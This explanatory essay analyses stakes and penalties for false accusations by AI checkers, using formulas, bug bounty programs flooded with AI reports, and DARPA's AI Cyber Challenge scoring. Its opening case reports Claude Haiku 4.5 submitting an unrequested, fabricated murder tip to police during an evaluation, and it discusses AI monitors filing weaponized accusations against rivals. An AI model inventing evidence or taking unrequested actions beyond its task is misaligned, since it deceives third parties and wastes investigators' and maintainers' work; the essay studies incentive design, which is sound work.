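# Making AI critics pay for false alarms: stakes and penalties for unfounded accusations

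## When an accusation is worth making

Under a penalty for false alarms, anyone who reports a fault in another's work or conduct loses something if the report fails. Courts apply such penalties to people who bring baseless suits, and some blockchain networks write them into software. They matter for artificial intelligence because developers now use AI systems to check the output of other AI systems, and may reward the checker for the faults it reports. If the checker loses nothing for a wrong report, it has reason to report too much, and if it also competes with the system it checks, it may accuse that system simply to damage it. If the penalty is too heavy, honest checkers stay silent about faults they are unsure of.

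In one case from 2026, there was no penalty. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. In the tip, quoted by Hutchinson (2026) in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street whose name it had taken from the page. There had been no sighting, and according to Anthropic's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page did not even contain a description of the perpetrator.

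Nobody had asked the model for a tip. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told it to think up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms in general.

The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators, so it did little harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as "minimal". Still, other people bore the consequences. Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7, which was 81 days after the model sent the tip. The police then had to search their tip records, and called the delay "unacceptable".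 Anthropic briefed the White House and said it was modifying its training to make such behavior less likely. If the tip had gone through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. No account of the episode mentions anything the model stood to lose by submitting the tip.

In this episode the model was the accuser, meaning the person or AI system that reports a fault or violation by another, though only marginally, since its tip named nobody. The police were the adjudicator, the party that rules on whether an accusation holds. In other cases the adjudicator is a court, a program, a vote or another model. The tip was a false alarm, meaning an accusation that is wrong, whether by mistake or on purpose. The episode lacked a stake, which is something the accuser loses if the accusation fails.

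### What an AI system can lose

A human informant who is fined is the same person who chose to inform. With an AI accuser, the party that can pay is usually not the AI that filed the report, so the effect of a stake depends on which of them bears it.

A developer can deduct the stake from the model's reward during training. A program scores what the model does, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. Subtracting points for each failed accusation changes the model and every copy made afterwards. This works even if the model has no desires and doesn't know the penalty exists. But only the developer can apply the penalty, and only during training. The penalty also teaches the model to satisfy whichever adjudicator did the grading, even where that adjudicator was wrong.

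Once a model is in use, a penalty can lower its reputation score, reduce the influence of its reports, or remove its right to file them. Such a penalty doesn't change the model's weights, so it affects the model's conduct only if news of it enters the model's context and the model takes it into account. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yu, 2026) deals with this problem for AI agents that write product listings for online merchants. Yu combines a reputation penalty with a routine that makes the agent reflect, which runs only in rounds when the agent's score has fallen. Yu also asks whether such a penalty could protect buyers even if the agent keeps lying. The same could apply to accusations, since listeners can discount the next charge from an accuser with a low score. This limits the damage even if the accuser learns nothing, at least until it comes back under a new name.

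When a deposit is forfeited, the operator, meaning the person or firm that runs the model, loses the money. The loss does not directly change a model with fixed weights, which will file the same report again, but it gives the operator a reason to choose another model, rewrite the instructions, or have somebody read the reports before they go out. In the Philadelphia case, a fine for false tips could have given Anthropic a reason to add form submissions to the list of forbidden acts beforehand, though it could not have influenced Claude Haiku 4.5 on the night of July 18.

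### The accuser's break-even point

Suppose that the accuser earns a reward R if the adjudicator upholds the charge and loses a stake S if the adjudicator rejects it. Let p be the chance that the charge succeeds. For now the adjudicator never errs, so p is also the chance that the charge is true. The accuser's expected gain from filing is

pR − (1 − p)S.

Filing pays when this is above zero. Moving the second term across gives pR > S − pS, and collecting the terms in p gives

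p > S/(R + S).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of success above which an accusation is worth making. If the stake equals the reward, it is one half. If the stake is zero, it is also zero, and an accusation with any chance of success is worth making. The Philadelphia tip was even less constrained. The model had to carry out a task on a webpage, and sending the form completed the task whether or not the tip was true, so the incentive to send it did not depend on p.

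The rule can describe a model's behavior even if the model never does this calculation. Training with a reward of R and a penalty of S pushes a model toward whichever behavior scores higher on average, and we can use the formula to work out which one that is. Experiments are needed to show how closely real models follow the rule.

The value of p depends on both the accuser's skill and the base rate, which is how often the fault occurs among the things checked. Suppose a monitor (an AI accuser whose job is checking) flags 90% of faulty programs and 4% of sound ones. If one program in a hundred is faulty, a flag is right about 19% of the time. If two in a hundred are faulty, it is right about 31% of the time. An accuser with a break-even probability of 0.20 should therefore keep quiet in the first setting and speak in the second, even though the detector and the evidence are the same.

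### What a report is worth to everyone else

The accuser's rule leaves out the people who have to deal with the report. Let B be the benefit of a true report, H the harm a false one does, and V the verification cost, which is what it takes to find out whether the accusation is true. Somebody pays V in either case. The expected value of a report to everyone affected is then

pB − (1 − p)H − V,

the same form of sum that Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, use for the findings of OpenAI's code reviewer. R and S do not appear in it because they only move value between the accuser and whoever runs the scheme. Setting the sum above zero and solving for p gives

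p > (H + V)/(B + H).

Whoever sets the stake wants the two thresholds to agree, so that the accuser files exactly those reports that are worth having. Equating them and solving for S gives

S = R(H + V)/(B − V).

Suppose a true report is worth 1,000, a false one does 200 in harm, and verifying a report costs 40. A report is then worth having when p, the probability that it is true, exceeds 240/1,200, or 0.20. If the reward is 100, the stake should be 100 × 240/960, or 25. The accuser then breaks even at p = 25/125, which is also 0.20.

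The threshold depends only on the ratio of stake to reward, so a scheme that doubles its rewards must also double its stakes to keep the same threshold. The right stake rises with the cost of verification. It would be 50 if checking a report cost 200 instead of 40, and 20 if checking were free. Once V reaches B, no stake is right, because even a report that is certain to be true isn't worth confirming.

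The table compares the stake of 25 with one that is too low and one that is too high. For each, it shows the expected gain from a long-shot accusation (p = 0.10) and from one with an even chance (p = 0.50).

| | Break-even probability | Gain at p = 0.10 | Gain at p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | 0.20 | −120 | +360 |
| Accuser, stake of 5 | 0.05 | +5.5 | +47.5 |
| Accuser, stake of 25 | 0.20 | −12.5 | +37.5 |
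| Accuser, stake of 400 | 0.80 | −350 | −150 |

If the stake is 5, the accuser profits from making accusations that are unlikely to be right, each of which leaves everyone else 120 worse off. Raising the stake to 400 makes it withhold any accusation it is less than 80% sure of, including one with an even chance of being right that would have been worth 360.

Whether it is worse to set the stake too low or too high depends on what suspicions the accuser has. Suppose it has 1,000 of them, spread evenly from hopeless to certain. The correct stake of 25 then yields a total benefit of about 384,000, compared with about 370,000 for a stake of 5 and only about 168,000 for a stake of 400. A cautious designer should therefore err on the low side, but only if the suspicions are spread this evenly. An AI system can generate weak suspicions with almost no effort. If it adds 5,000 long shots at p = 0.10,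 the stake of 5 lets all of them through at a loss of 600,000, while the stake of 25 stops them.

In practice nobody knows B, H and V to two significant figures, and their values differ from one report to the next. The formula is more reliable for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

### When the adjudicator makes mistakes

Real adjudicators err in both directions. Suppose that this one upholds 5% of false charges and rejects 30% of true ones. From here on, p means the chance that the charge is true, and the chance that the adjudicator upholds it is

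0.70p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.65p.

With a stake of 25, the accuser still needs a 0.20 chance of winning. That chance is now 0.05 + 0.65p, which exceeds 0.20 only when p is above about 0.23. Charges with p between 0.20 and 0.23 were worth filing before but no longer are.

That shift is small, but the errors matter far more at the extremes. Without errors, a fabricated charge, with p at zero, lost every time, so any stake made it unprofitable. With them, it wins 5% of the time. At a stake of 5, the accuser gains 5 in expected reward and loses 4.75 in expected forfeits, for a profit of 0.25 per fabrication. A person might not bother for that amount, but a program that can file 100,000 fabrications makes 25,000 and leaves everyone else with at least 24 million in harm and checking.

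An accuser that is certain of its charge still wins only 70% of the time. With a stake of 400, it expects to gain 70 and lose 120, so it does not report even the faults it is sure of. For this adjudicator and this reward, the stake must be above about 5.3 to make invented charges unprofitable and below about 233 to make certain ones worthwhile. A worse adjudicator narrows that range from both sides. If it upheld true and false charges equally often, the range would disappear, and no stake could separate good accusations from bad ones.

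Whether the designer should raise or lower the stake in response to these errors depends on how much good a true report does after the adjudicator rejects it. It may do just as much good, for example if the accused party quietly fixes the fault. Reports are then still worth having above 0.20, and cutting the stake to about 22 brings the accuser's threshold back to that level. If a rejected report does no good, the expected benefit of a true one falls from 1,000 to 700 and the threshold for everyone rises to about 0.27, so the stake should rise to about 29.

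### Why honest accusers pay too

An accuser loses its stake when the ruling goes against it, whatever its motives, because the ruling does not reveal them. In the running example, a report is worth having at p = 0.25, yet three in four such reports are wrong, and an honest accuser loses as much on each wrong report as a liar loses on a fabrication. The expected gain is still positive, at 6.25 per report if the adjudicator never errs. But there is about a one in eighteen chance that ten such reports will all fail, for a loss of 250. A large operator filing thousands of reports can ignore such a loss, but a small one may not survive it and will keep its doubtful reports to itself, even though everyone would be better off hearing them.

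The work of reporting has a similar effect. If documenting a fault properly takes effort equivalent to 10, the break-even probability rises from 0.20 to 35/125, or 0.28. Careful accusers put in this effort and careless ones mostly do not, so a flat stake can deter careful reports, the kind a scheme most needs, more than careless ones. Raising the reward and the stake together helps somewhat. At a reward of 1,000 and a stake of 250, the same effort raises the threshold only to about 0.21, but an honest accuser loses more each time a report fails.

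Weaponized accusations, those filed to harm the accused, make the conflict sharper. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) counts a report as abuse if the agent filing it states a competitive motive, even when the rival did break the rules. Such an accuser gains something outside the scheme, perhaps a rival's delay or exclusion, and may gain it whatever the ruling. If that gain is worth 150, the stake must exceed 150 to make a fabricated charge unprofitable, even under a perfect adjudicator. With a reward of 100, an honest accuser with no rival to hurt must then be more than 60% sure before it gains by reporting. Reports made with between 20% and 60% confidence are therefore lost, and each is worth up to 480.

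Part of the difficulty is that the accuser must either make a full accusation or stay silent. It could instead report how likely the fault is and be rewarded by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the accuser the highest expected reward for reporting the probability it actually believes. An accuser that is 25% sure can then say so, and whoever receives the report can decide whether that is enough to justify checking.

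## Bug bounty programs flooded with AI-written reports

A bug bounty is a software company's standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws in its code. Usually anyone can file a report. The company's engineers, or a platform the company hires, decide whether the flaw is real and pay according to its severity. Reporters who are wrong usually lose only the time they spent on the report. That used to deter most careless reports, because finding a plausible flaw and writing it up took real work.

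The curl bug bounty shows how much depended on that work. curl is a free program for transferring data over networks. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. The project began paying for reports in 2019. According to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*, it received 477 reports, confirmed 73 of them (about 15%) as vulnerabilities and paid an average of $1,220 per vulnerability.

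Without a stake, a reporter breaks even when the probability of earning the reward equals the cost of filing divided by the reward. Suppose a careful report takes a person $400 of work. At curl's average reward, filing pays only if the chance of success is above 33%. If a language model drafts the report for $5, the threshold drops to 0.4%, or about one in 244. Somebody who files 1,000 such reports and is right 1% of the time spends $5,000 and earns $12,200 in rewards.

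The recipient's costs do not fall in the same way. If an engineer spends $150 worth of time on each report, those 1,000 reports cost $150,000 to check and yield ten real flaws, at $15,000 apiece. At the old 15% rate each real flaw would have cost $1,000 to find in the pile. (Only the $1,220 is curl's figure. The other costs are illustrative.)

Bram Cohen, a programmer whose company runs a bug bounty, describes the same shift in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*. Working out a possible attack used to take more effort than checking it, and answering a follow-up question was a real burden for anyone who had sent in a weak report. Neither is true now. Cohen doesn't think most senders are frauds, and supposes that many build their own filters and find real bugs some of the time. That is what one would expect at a threshold of 0.4%, where a sincere sender can be wrong 99 times in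 100 and still make money.

### Closures and caps in 2026

curl gave up first. From 2025 the share of reports that its developers could confirm fell below 5%, and Stenberg ended the rewards on January 31, 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. Stenberg suspected that the money was a large part of the problem, since it attracted people who faced "little to no penalty" for wasting the developers' time. The flood was not yet general, though. Figures from HackerOne, the platform that hosted the bounty, showed that reports to other paying open-source programs, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly over the same year. Nobody has explained why curl fared so much worse.

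GitHub kept its bug bounty but split it into a public program and an invitation-only one. Under its rules for reports from July 27 (GitHub, 2026), the public program pays between $250 for a low-severity flaw and $10,000 for a critical one, while the invitation-only program pays $1,000 to $30,000 or more. Researchers qualify for the invitation-only program with one critical finding, two high-severity ones, four medium or seven low. In the public program, researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne get up to four initial submissions. GitHub attributes the change to a growing queue and to "low-effort and AI-generated reports", but gives no figures for either.

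Apple limited how many reports a researcher may have open at once. It introduced the limit in June, and the Financial Times made it public in August, according to *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* (Ticong, 2026). Apple hasn't disclosed the number. A researcher who reaches it reportedly has to wait 30 days, although Apple told the Financial Times, in a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, that researchers "can easily request an increase".

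Google went further and, on October 1, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source program, which covers software such as the Go programming language and the web framework Angular. It attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

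### Limiting who may file, and how often

A cap limits how many reports each person can submit, regardless of their quality, so it can block good ones. According to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026), the security startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find more than 50 bugs in macOS in three weeks, including an exploit that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Bynario could not report the exploit because it had reached Apple's limit after five reports that year. Apple contacted the firm only after the Financial Times took up the story. If a report counts as open until Apple fixes the flaw, such a cap may restrict accurate reporters more than inaccurate ones, since reviewers can close a false report as soon as they have refuted it.

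GitHub's entry rule uses a little more information. A newcomer who is right 15% of the time, the old average at curl, has about a 48% chance of getting at least one of four trial reports right. A mass filer who is right 1% of the time has about a 4% chance. The rule separates the two fairly well, but it turns away about half of the ordinary newcomers, and the mass filer can open more accounts. Stenberg tried banning people who sent in AI-written reports and found, according to the Linux news site LWN, that they could return the next day under a new name. Asking reporters to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it.

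Sherlock, a company that organizes security reviews of blockchain software, made researchers' pay depend on their records without taking a deposit. It ran audit contests, in which many researchers examined the same code and shared a prize pool, and received hundreds of invalid reports in every contest. At first it charged a cash penalty for each invalid report. It then dropped the penalty and withheld a researcher's winnings until the account had at least two valid reports and at least 20% of its reports were valid, when it paid them in full.

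The 20% rule allowed four invalid reports for each valid one, however large the prize. Somebody who was right 1% of the time would almost never be paid, while a researcher with a strong record could still submit some speculative reports. Requiring two valid reports made it less useful to spread guesses over many accounts. The scheme also asked for no money up front, which matters to newcomers. But it works only on people who come back. An accuser with one important flaw to report has no record to lose, and must find a second flaw before being paid. Sherlock has since replaced the contests with a different service, and these rules contain no figures on whether invalid reports declined.

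Most programs also ask for proof. Apple requires a reliable way to reproduce the flaw, and GitHub's *Raising the bar* urges newcomers to prepare a working demonstration before they file. This means more work for the filer and less for the reviewer, at least if the demonstration is genuine. A commenter on Cohen's post had seen AI-written demonstrations that were themselves hard to follow and refute, which gave reviewers two things to debunk instead of one. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has a stricter rule. For most flaws, it accepts only a demonstration that runs on a small private copy of the network or in a reproducible test of the network's state. It rejects tests of isolated pieces of code because they miss the defenses that real nodes have.

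An AI reviewer can also run a demonstration of this kind. The foundation publishes its rules in a form meant for AI agents, with a checklist for confirming that the target is in scope, assessing the severity, checking that the demonstration is of the right type, and then reproducing the flaw. Sherlock's *Bug bounties* offers AI tools that look for duplicates and draft replies, while people keep the decision. Such tools can reduce the work of checking, but sorting still takes the most effort, even for a capable team. When the foundation's own researchers sent AI agents to search Ethereum's software, the agents found a real flaw that could be used to knock a node offline remotely. According to Unchained's *Ethereum Foundation's AI agents found a real validator bug*, little of the effort went into finding bugs and most went into separating the real ones from those that only looked real.

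### Programs that charge

A deposit directly changes a reporter's incentives. Blockchain platforms already require them, perhaps because their users hold digital money and are used to locking it up. Code4rena's *Bounties* sets a deposit of 25 USDC, a digital currency (about $25). Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* lets each program choose the amount and gives $10 and $100 as examples. Most of Sherlock's bounties also require a deposit. The Ethereum Foundation requires reporters to destroy a small amount of ether, the network's currency, before they can submit a report.

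| Platform | Amount | Reporter gets it back for | Reporter loses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code4rena | 25 USDC | Valid reports, and flaws the software maker chooses not to fix | Invalid reports and spam |
| Cantina | Varies; $10 and $100 in its examples | Valid reports and honest mistakes | Spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, inflated severity, repeated abuse |
| Sherlock | Varies by program | Depends on the program | Publicly known bugs, among others |
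| Ethereum Foundation | A small sum in ether | Nothing | Every report |

At curl's average reward and a drafting cost of $5, a deposit of $25 that the filer loses on every failed report would raise the break-even probability of success from 0.4% to 2.4%. A deposit of $100 would raise it to 8%. With either deposit, a mass filer with a 1% hit rate would lose money instead of making a profit. A deposit of about $59 would have made filing unprofitable even at the 5% rate that curl saw in 2025. So Cohen's suggestion of around $100 is about right for ordinary software bounties.

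A $100 deposit is much too small for the largest bounties. Sherlock advertises a program for Aave, a blockchain lending service, that pays at least $100,000 for a critical flaw. The threshold for that reward would be about 0.1%, and raising it to 5% would take a deposit of more than $5,000. No published deposit comes near that. A small deposit may still discourage people who would have to set up a payment account or who can't afford to have money tied up in hundreds of reports at once. But it would do so by being inconvenient, and it would inconvenience first-time reporters most.

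The refund rules matter as much as the amounts. Code4rena keeps the deposit whenever a report is invalid, so a careful researcher who misreads the code loses as much as a spammer. Cantina returns the deposit after an honest mistake. If Cantina's reviewers classify only half of a mass filer's failures as spam, a $100 deposit deters that filer only as much as a $50 deposit would under Code4rena's rule, and the threshold drops from 8% to about 4%. But careful reporters risk almost nothing, provided the reviewers recognize them as careful.

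The drawback is that somebody now has to judge the reporter's effort as well as the flaw. Cantina treats AI-generated reports like low-effort ones, but curl's experience with declarations suggests that it is hard to establish who or what wrote a text. It is also unclear why authorship should matter. Cohen doesn't object to real flaws found by AI, and he expects disputes over which mistakes were "earnest". If there are too many disputes, he would charge a fee outright and let the recipient decide on refunds.

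Whether a reporter loses a deposit can depend on how the program defines a "valid" report. curl's developers received 45 AI findings in one batch, and Stenberg reports that they accepted five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a recommended fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. If each finding had required a deposit, a program that refunds deposits only for vulnerabilities would have kept 40 of them, while one that refunds them for any real bug would have kept four.

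The rules of these platforms give no figures for the volume or quality of reports before and after deposits were introduced, so the case that deposits work in practice rests mostly on the arithmetic. The Ethereum Foundation warns of slow replies "due to a large increase in reports" on the same form that requires the payment. Either the payment has not stopped the increase or the foundation introduced it in response. Code4rena won't settle the question, because it has announced that it is closing. Immunefi, another blockchain security company, is taking over its clients and researchers, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'*.

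### The case against charging

Stenberg considered an entrance fee for curl and decided against it. Handling small payments from many countries, refunds and disputed charges is a burden. More importantly, a fee would keep some people from reporting, including some who had found real flaws. For a student in a poor country, $100 may be a lot of money, and a deposit in digital currency shuts out anyone who has none. Bad luck also hurts small reporters most. A beginner who is right 15% of the time has about a one in five chance of losing the first ten deposits, or $250 at Code4rena.

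Cantina's refunds solve much of this problem, since beginners get the deposit back after each honest failure. A program can also combine the remedies by giving newcomers a few free reports, as GitHub does, and asking for a deposit only after those have failed. Neither measure helps people who can't raise the deposit, so programs would also need waivers, which attract people with many accounts.

A second worry is that a finder who has to pay a deposit may instead publish the flaw or sell it to an attacker. The deposit seems unlikely to cause this where the bounty is generous. Someone with good evidence for a $5,000 flaw has little reason to give up the reward over a refundable $25, and someone willing to deal with criminals could already do so when reporting was free. The objection is stronger where there is no bounty. Since February, curl has offered no reward, so people who report flaws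 to it are volunteering, and any fee would leave them out of pocket. A project can hardly drop its rewards and also charge for reports, which may be one reason Stenberg, who preferred to drop the rewards, left the fee as something to try later.

A deposit deters most spammers who file to earn money, even well-funded ones, because it makes each long-shot report a losing bet. Critics also say that well-funded spammers will simply pay, and this is true of those who want something other than money. Someone who wanted to exhaust a project's developers could send 1,000 false reports with a $25 deposit on each and impose $150,000 worth of checking for $30,000, including drafting. A company that wanted to advertise its AI by the number of reports it had filed might treat the deposits as a marketing expense.

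Charging reporters also gives whoever receives the money a reason to cheat. Cohen concedes that swindlers could set up bounties for fake projects, collect the fees and never pay a reward. Honest programs have a milder version of this problem. At Code4rena, the software maker normally rules on reports that it would have to pay for, and Code4rena appoints other judges for an appeal only if the maker agrees. A reporter who disagrees with Sherlock's judge can take the case to a committee for $1,000, which makes little sense for a reward of $500. The Ethereum Foundation requires the money to be destroyed, which removes any profit from collecting fees, and the reader who commented on Cohen's post proposed giving forfeited deposits to charity. Under both arrangements, the money no longer pays for checking reports.

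### When the reports are true

In the weeks after curl ended its rewards, far fewer reports arrived, although Stenberg noted that the project had also changed platforms, which may have confused people. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. Soon it was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, and the reports were better than ever before. On average, more than 11% of reports in 2026 were confirmed, compared with less than 5% the year before.

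Better AI tools probably explain much of this, so we can't tell from the numbers how ending the rewards affected quality. But people will clearly file many reports even without pay. A penalty for false alarms would not have solved curl's problem either, because the reports overwhelming the developers by then were detailed, made in good faith and often true. When a report is right, the reporter gets the deposit back, and the developers still have to verify the flaw, assess it, write a patch, find out when the bug entered the code, and draft a public advisory.

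Reports that did not describe a vulnerability also took time. In one week in April, the curl project received seven reports, most of them AI-assisted, and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Many of the reports it was rejecting at the time described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. By June, eighteen confirmed vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. From July 1 to August 3, the project accepted no vulnerability reports from anyone, under a policy Stenberg announced in *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. Like Google's freeze, this kept out both true and false reports.

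An AI system can create a backlog even if all its reports are accurate. Suppose one reported 5,000 real flaws to developers who had time to fix only 200. It would incur no penalty for false alarms, and the other 4,800 flaws would stay open.

Each report now also delays every report behind it. Once the developers are fully occupied, handling one more minor flaw means postponing something else, which may be more serious. A stake that depends on whether the report is true can't account for this delay, since valid reports cause it too. A charge on every report could, but the people helping the project would have to pay it, and those who help most often would pay the most.

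The alternative is to increase the number of reports that recipients can handle. Stenberg asks companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers, though he has little hope that they will. When he closed the bounty, he also complained that reporters would argue at length for their findings but rarely write a fix. Google's freeze may push some reporters to write fixes, because Google is directing researchers to its other bounties and to a program that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. A patch still needs review, but a reporter who supplies a good one has done some of the work that developers would otherwise do.

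## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: lower scores for wrong claims

In most bug bounties, people decide whether a report is true. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, software made most of these decisions, and AI systems made all the claims. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where their systems spent about 143 hours, without human help, searching 48 versions of real open-source programs, including curl, for security flaws and trying to fix them. The organizers had planted 63 flaws, of which the systems found 54 and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Most of what is known about the systems' mistakes comes from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the organizers' database and the code of all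 seven systems. Members of three of the teams, including the winner, helped write it.

A system could earn points for finding a flaw only by submitting a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes the program crash. The organizers' software then ran the input to see whether the crash recurred. This kind of check rarely errs, and an invented flaw has almost no chance of passing it.

The proof requirement also made accusers sort through their own suspicions, whereas at curl the developers receiving the reports had to do this. One finalist, Theori (2025), reports that an analysis tool in its system raised false alarms about 99.9% of the time. The system therefore had a language model score every suspicion, at about $0.001 each, and passed at most the top fifth to an AI agent that cost about $0.50 per suspicion. For 10,000 suspicions, the system would spend up to about $1,010 before trying to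 produce a crash.

### Points for proofs, patches and links

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out four kinds of submission.

| Submission | What it asserts | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | This input crashes the program | 2, falling to 1 | 0 |
| Patch | This change removes a flaw and breaks nothing else | 6, falling to 3 | 0 |
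| Assessment | This report from another tool is correct (or incorrect) | 1, falling to 0.5 | 0 |
| Bundle | These submissions concern the same flaw | Up to 7 | Down to −4 |

Systems had 12 hours to search a whole program, or six hours to search a recent change to a program. The value of a proof, patch or assessment fell steadily over that time, to half at the deadline.

Bundles were the only submissions that could lose points directly. A bundle that correctly linked a proof to a patch earned half their combined value, up to 4 points, plus as many as 3 more if it also linked them to one of the reports the organizers had sent out. If a link was wrong, the system lost half the combined value of the proof and the patch. (Zhang and colleagues give the largest loss as 7 points, but under DARPA's formula the extra points don't count when a link is wrong.) A system that linked a good proof to a good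 patch for a different flaw therefore lost as much as a correct link between them would have earned, so the break-even probability was one half.

The most common mistake carried a smaller penalty. The teams submitted 99 bundles, of which eight were wrong, seven of them because the patch had failed. A failed patch is worth nothing, so the system lost only half the value of the proof, or 1 point at most. Risking 1 point to gain 4 raises the expected score whenever the patch has more than a 20% chance of working. Systems could also revise or delete a bundle without penalty until the deadline.

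### The accuracy multiplier

For each challenge, the organizers added up a system's points and multiplied the total by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. DARPA wanted the multiplier to cancel whatever a system might gain from wrong submissions, so that guessing by brute force would not pay. Some submissions counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate.

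| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Reproducible crash from a new flaw | Crash that does not recur | Another working proof of the same flaw |
| Patch | Patch selected for scoring | Patch that does not apply, does not build or fixes no known flaw; duplicate patch | Patch that builds but fails the program's functional tests |
| Assessment | Correct final answer | Wrong answer, or one the system later replaced | |
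| Bundle | Correct links | Wrong or duplicate bundle | |

Malformed submissions were neutral too. DARPA excused patches that failed functional tests because developers routinely revise a patch after seeing the test results.

Duplicate proofs did not lower a system's accuracy, however many it sent. They could still lower its score, because the organizers scored only the last proof of each flaw, and later proofs were worth less. After its central machine ran out of memory, one system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 proofs, all of the same flaw, and these did not affect its accuracy. The organizers' software identified them as duplicates, which a human maintainer would otherwise have had to do.

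The next table shows how the multiplier works for a system that has found three flaws in one program and promptly submitted a proof, a patch and a bundle for each. All nine submissions are accurate, and together they are worth 36 points. The last column replaces the multiplier with a fixed stake of 1.5 points per wrong submission. With that stake, submitting a 6-point patch would break even if it had a 20% chance of being right.

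| Wrong submissions | r | Multiplier | Points kept | Cost of one more wrong submission | Points kept under a fixed stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.9999 | 36.0 | 0.04 | 34.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.996 | 35.9 | 0.18 | 31.5 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 33.8 | 0.51 | 22.5 |
| 27 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 24.6 | 0.42 | −4.5 |
| 81 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 12.4 | 0.12 | −85.5 |

The multiplier lowers a system's score very little when few submissions are wrong, because the fraction lost is the fourth power of the share of wrong submissions. A system loses 1/10,000 of its score if a tenth of its submissions are wrong, and 1/16 if half are.

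Each additional wrong submission takes away more points than the last until about 60% of submissions are wrong, and fewer after that. In this example, the loss never exceeds about 0.55 points per submission. Even at that peak, submitting a 6-point patch raises the expected score if the patch has more than about an 8% chance of being right. The penalty is still enough to stop brute force, because a system whose patches each have a 1% chance of being right would expect to gain from its first two guesses and lose from the third.

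A fixed stake takes the same amount for the first mistake as for the eighty-first. It would penalize a system for a few early errors, which barely affect the multiplier, and it could take more than the system had earned. The multiplier can only reduce what a system has earned on the same challenge, so a system that has earned nothing there loses nothing by filing wrong claims. Past the peak, each wrong claim also lowers the score by less than the one before, so a system whose accuracy on a program is already poor has less and less reason to stop.

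### What inaccuracy cost the teams

| Team | Accurate patches | Points lost to inaccuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 31 of 37 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 19 of 24 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 20 of 63 | 16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 14 of 60 | 13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 11 of 11 | 0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 3 of 4 | 0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 of 3 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

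Altogether the seven teams lost about 32 points, less than 3% of what they had earned. But Theori lost 16.3 of those points, which dropped it from second place to third. Without the multiplier, Theori would have had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits 220.0. Second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million, so the lost points reduced Theori's prize by $1.5 million. Before the data came out, Trail of Bits (2025) wrote that accuracy was probably a determining factor in its own second-place finish.

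Because prizes depended on rank, the stakes were hard to judge in advance. Theori could have lost 7.6 points before falling behind, and Team Atlanta could have lost 173 and still won, but neither could have known these margins when it designed its system.

Theori lost only about a quarter of a point per mistake, counting its 43 inaccurate patches and 21 proofs that did not reproduce. At that rate, submitting a patch that would earn 3 to 6 points if right breaks even at a 4% to 8% chance of being right. Theori's patches were right 32% of the time, so submitting doubtful ones was reasonable, at least on average.

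Zhang and colleagues found that most of the invalid patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because the systems wrote patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. If so, Theori lost points largely for submitting duplicates, and could have avoided much of the penalty without holding back any good patches. Team Atlanta calculates that Theori's overall accuracy of 44% gives a multiplier of about 0.90, which would mean a loss of nearly 10%. The actual loss was 7.2%, because the organizers applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, so the bursts lowered Theori's score only on the challenges where they occurred.

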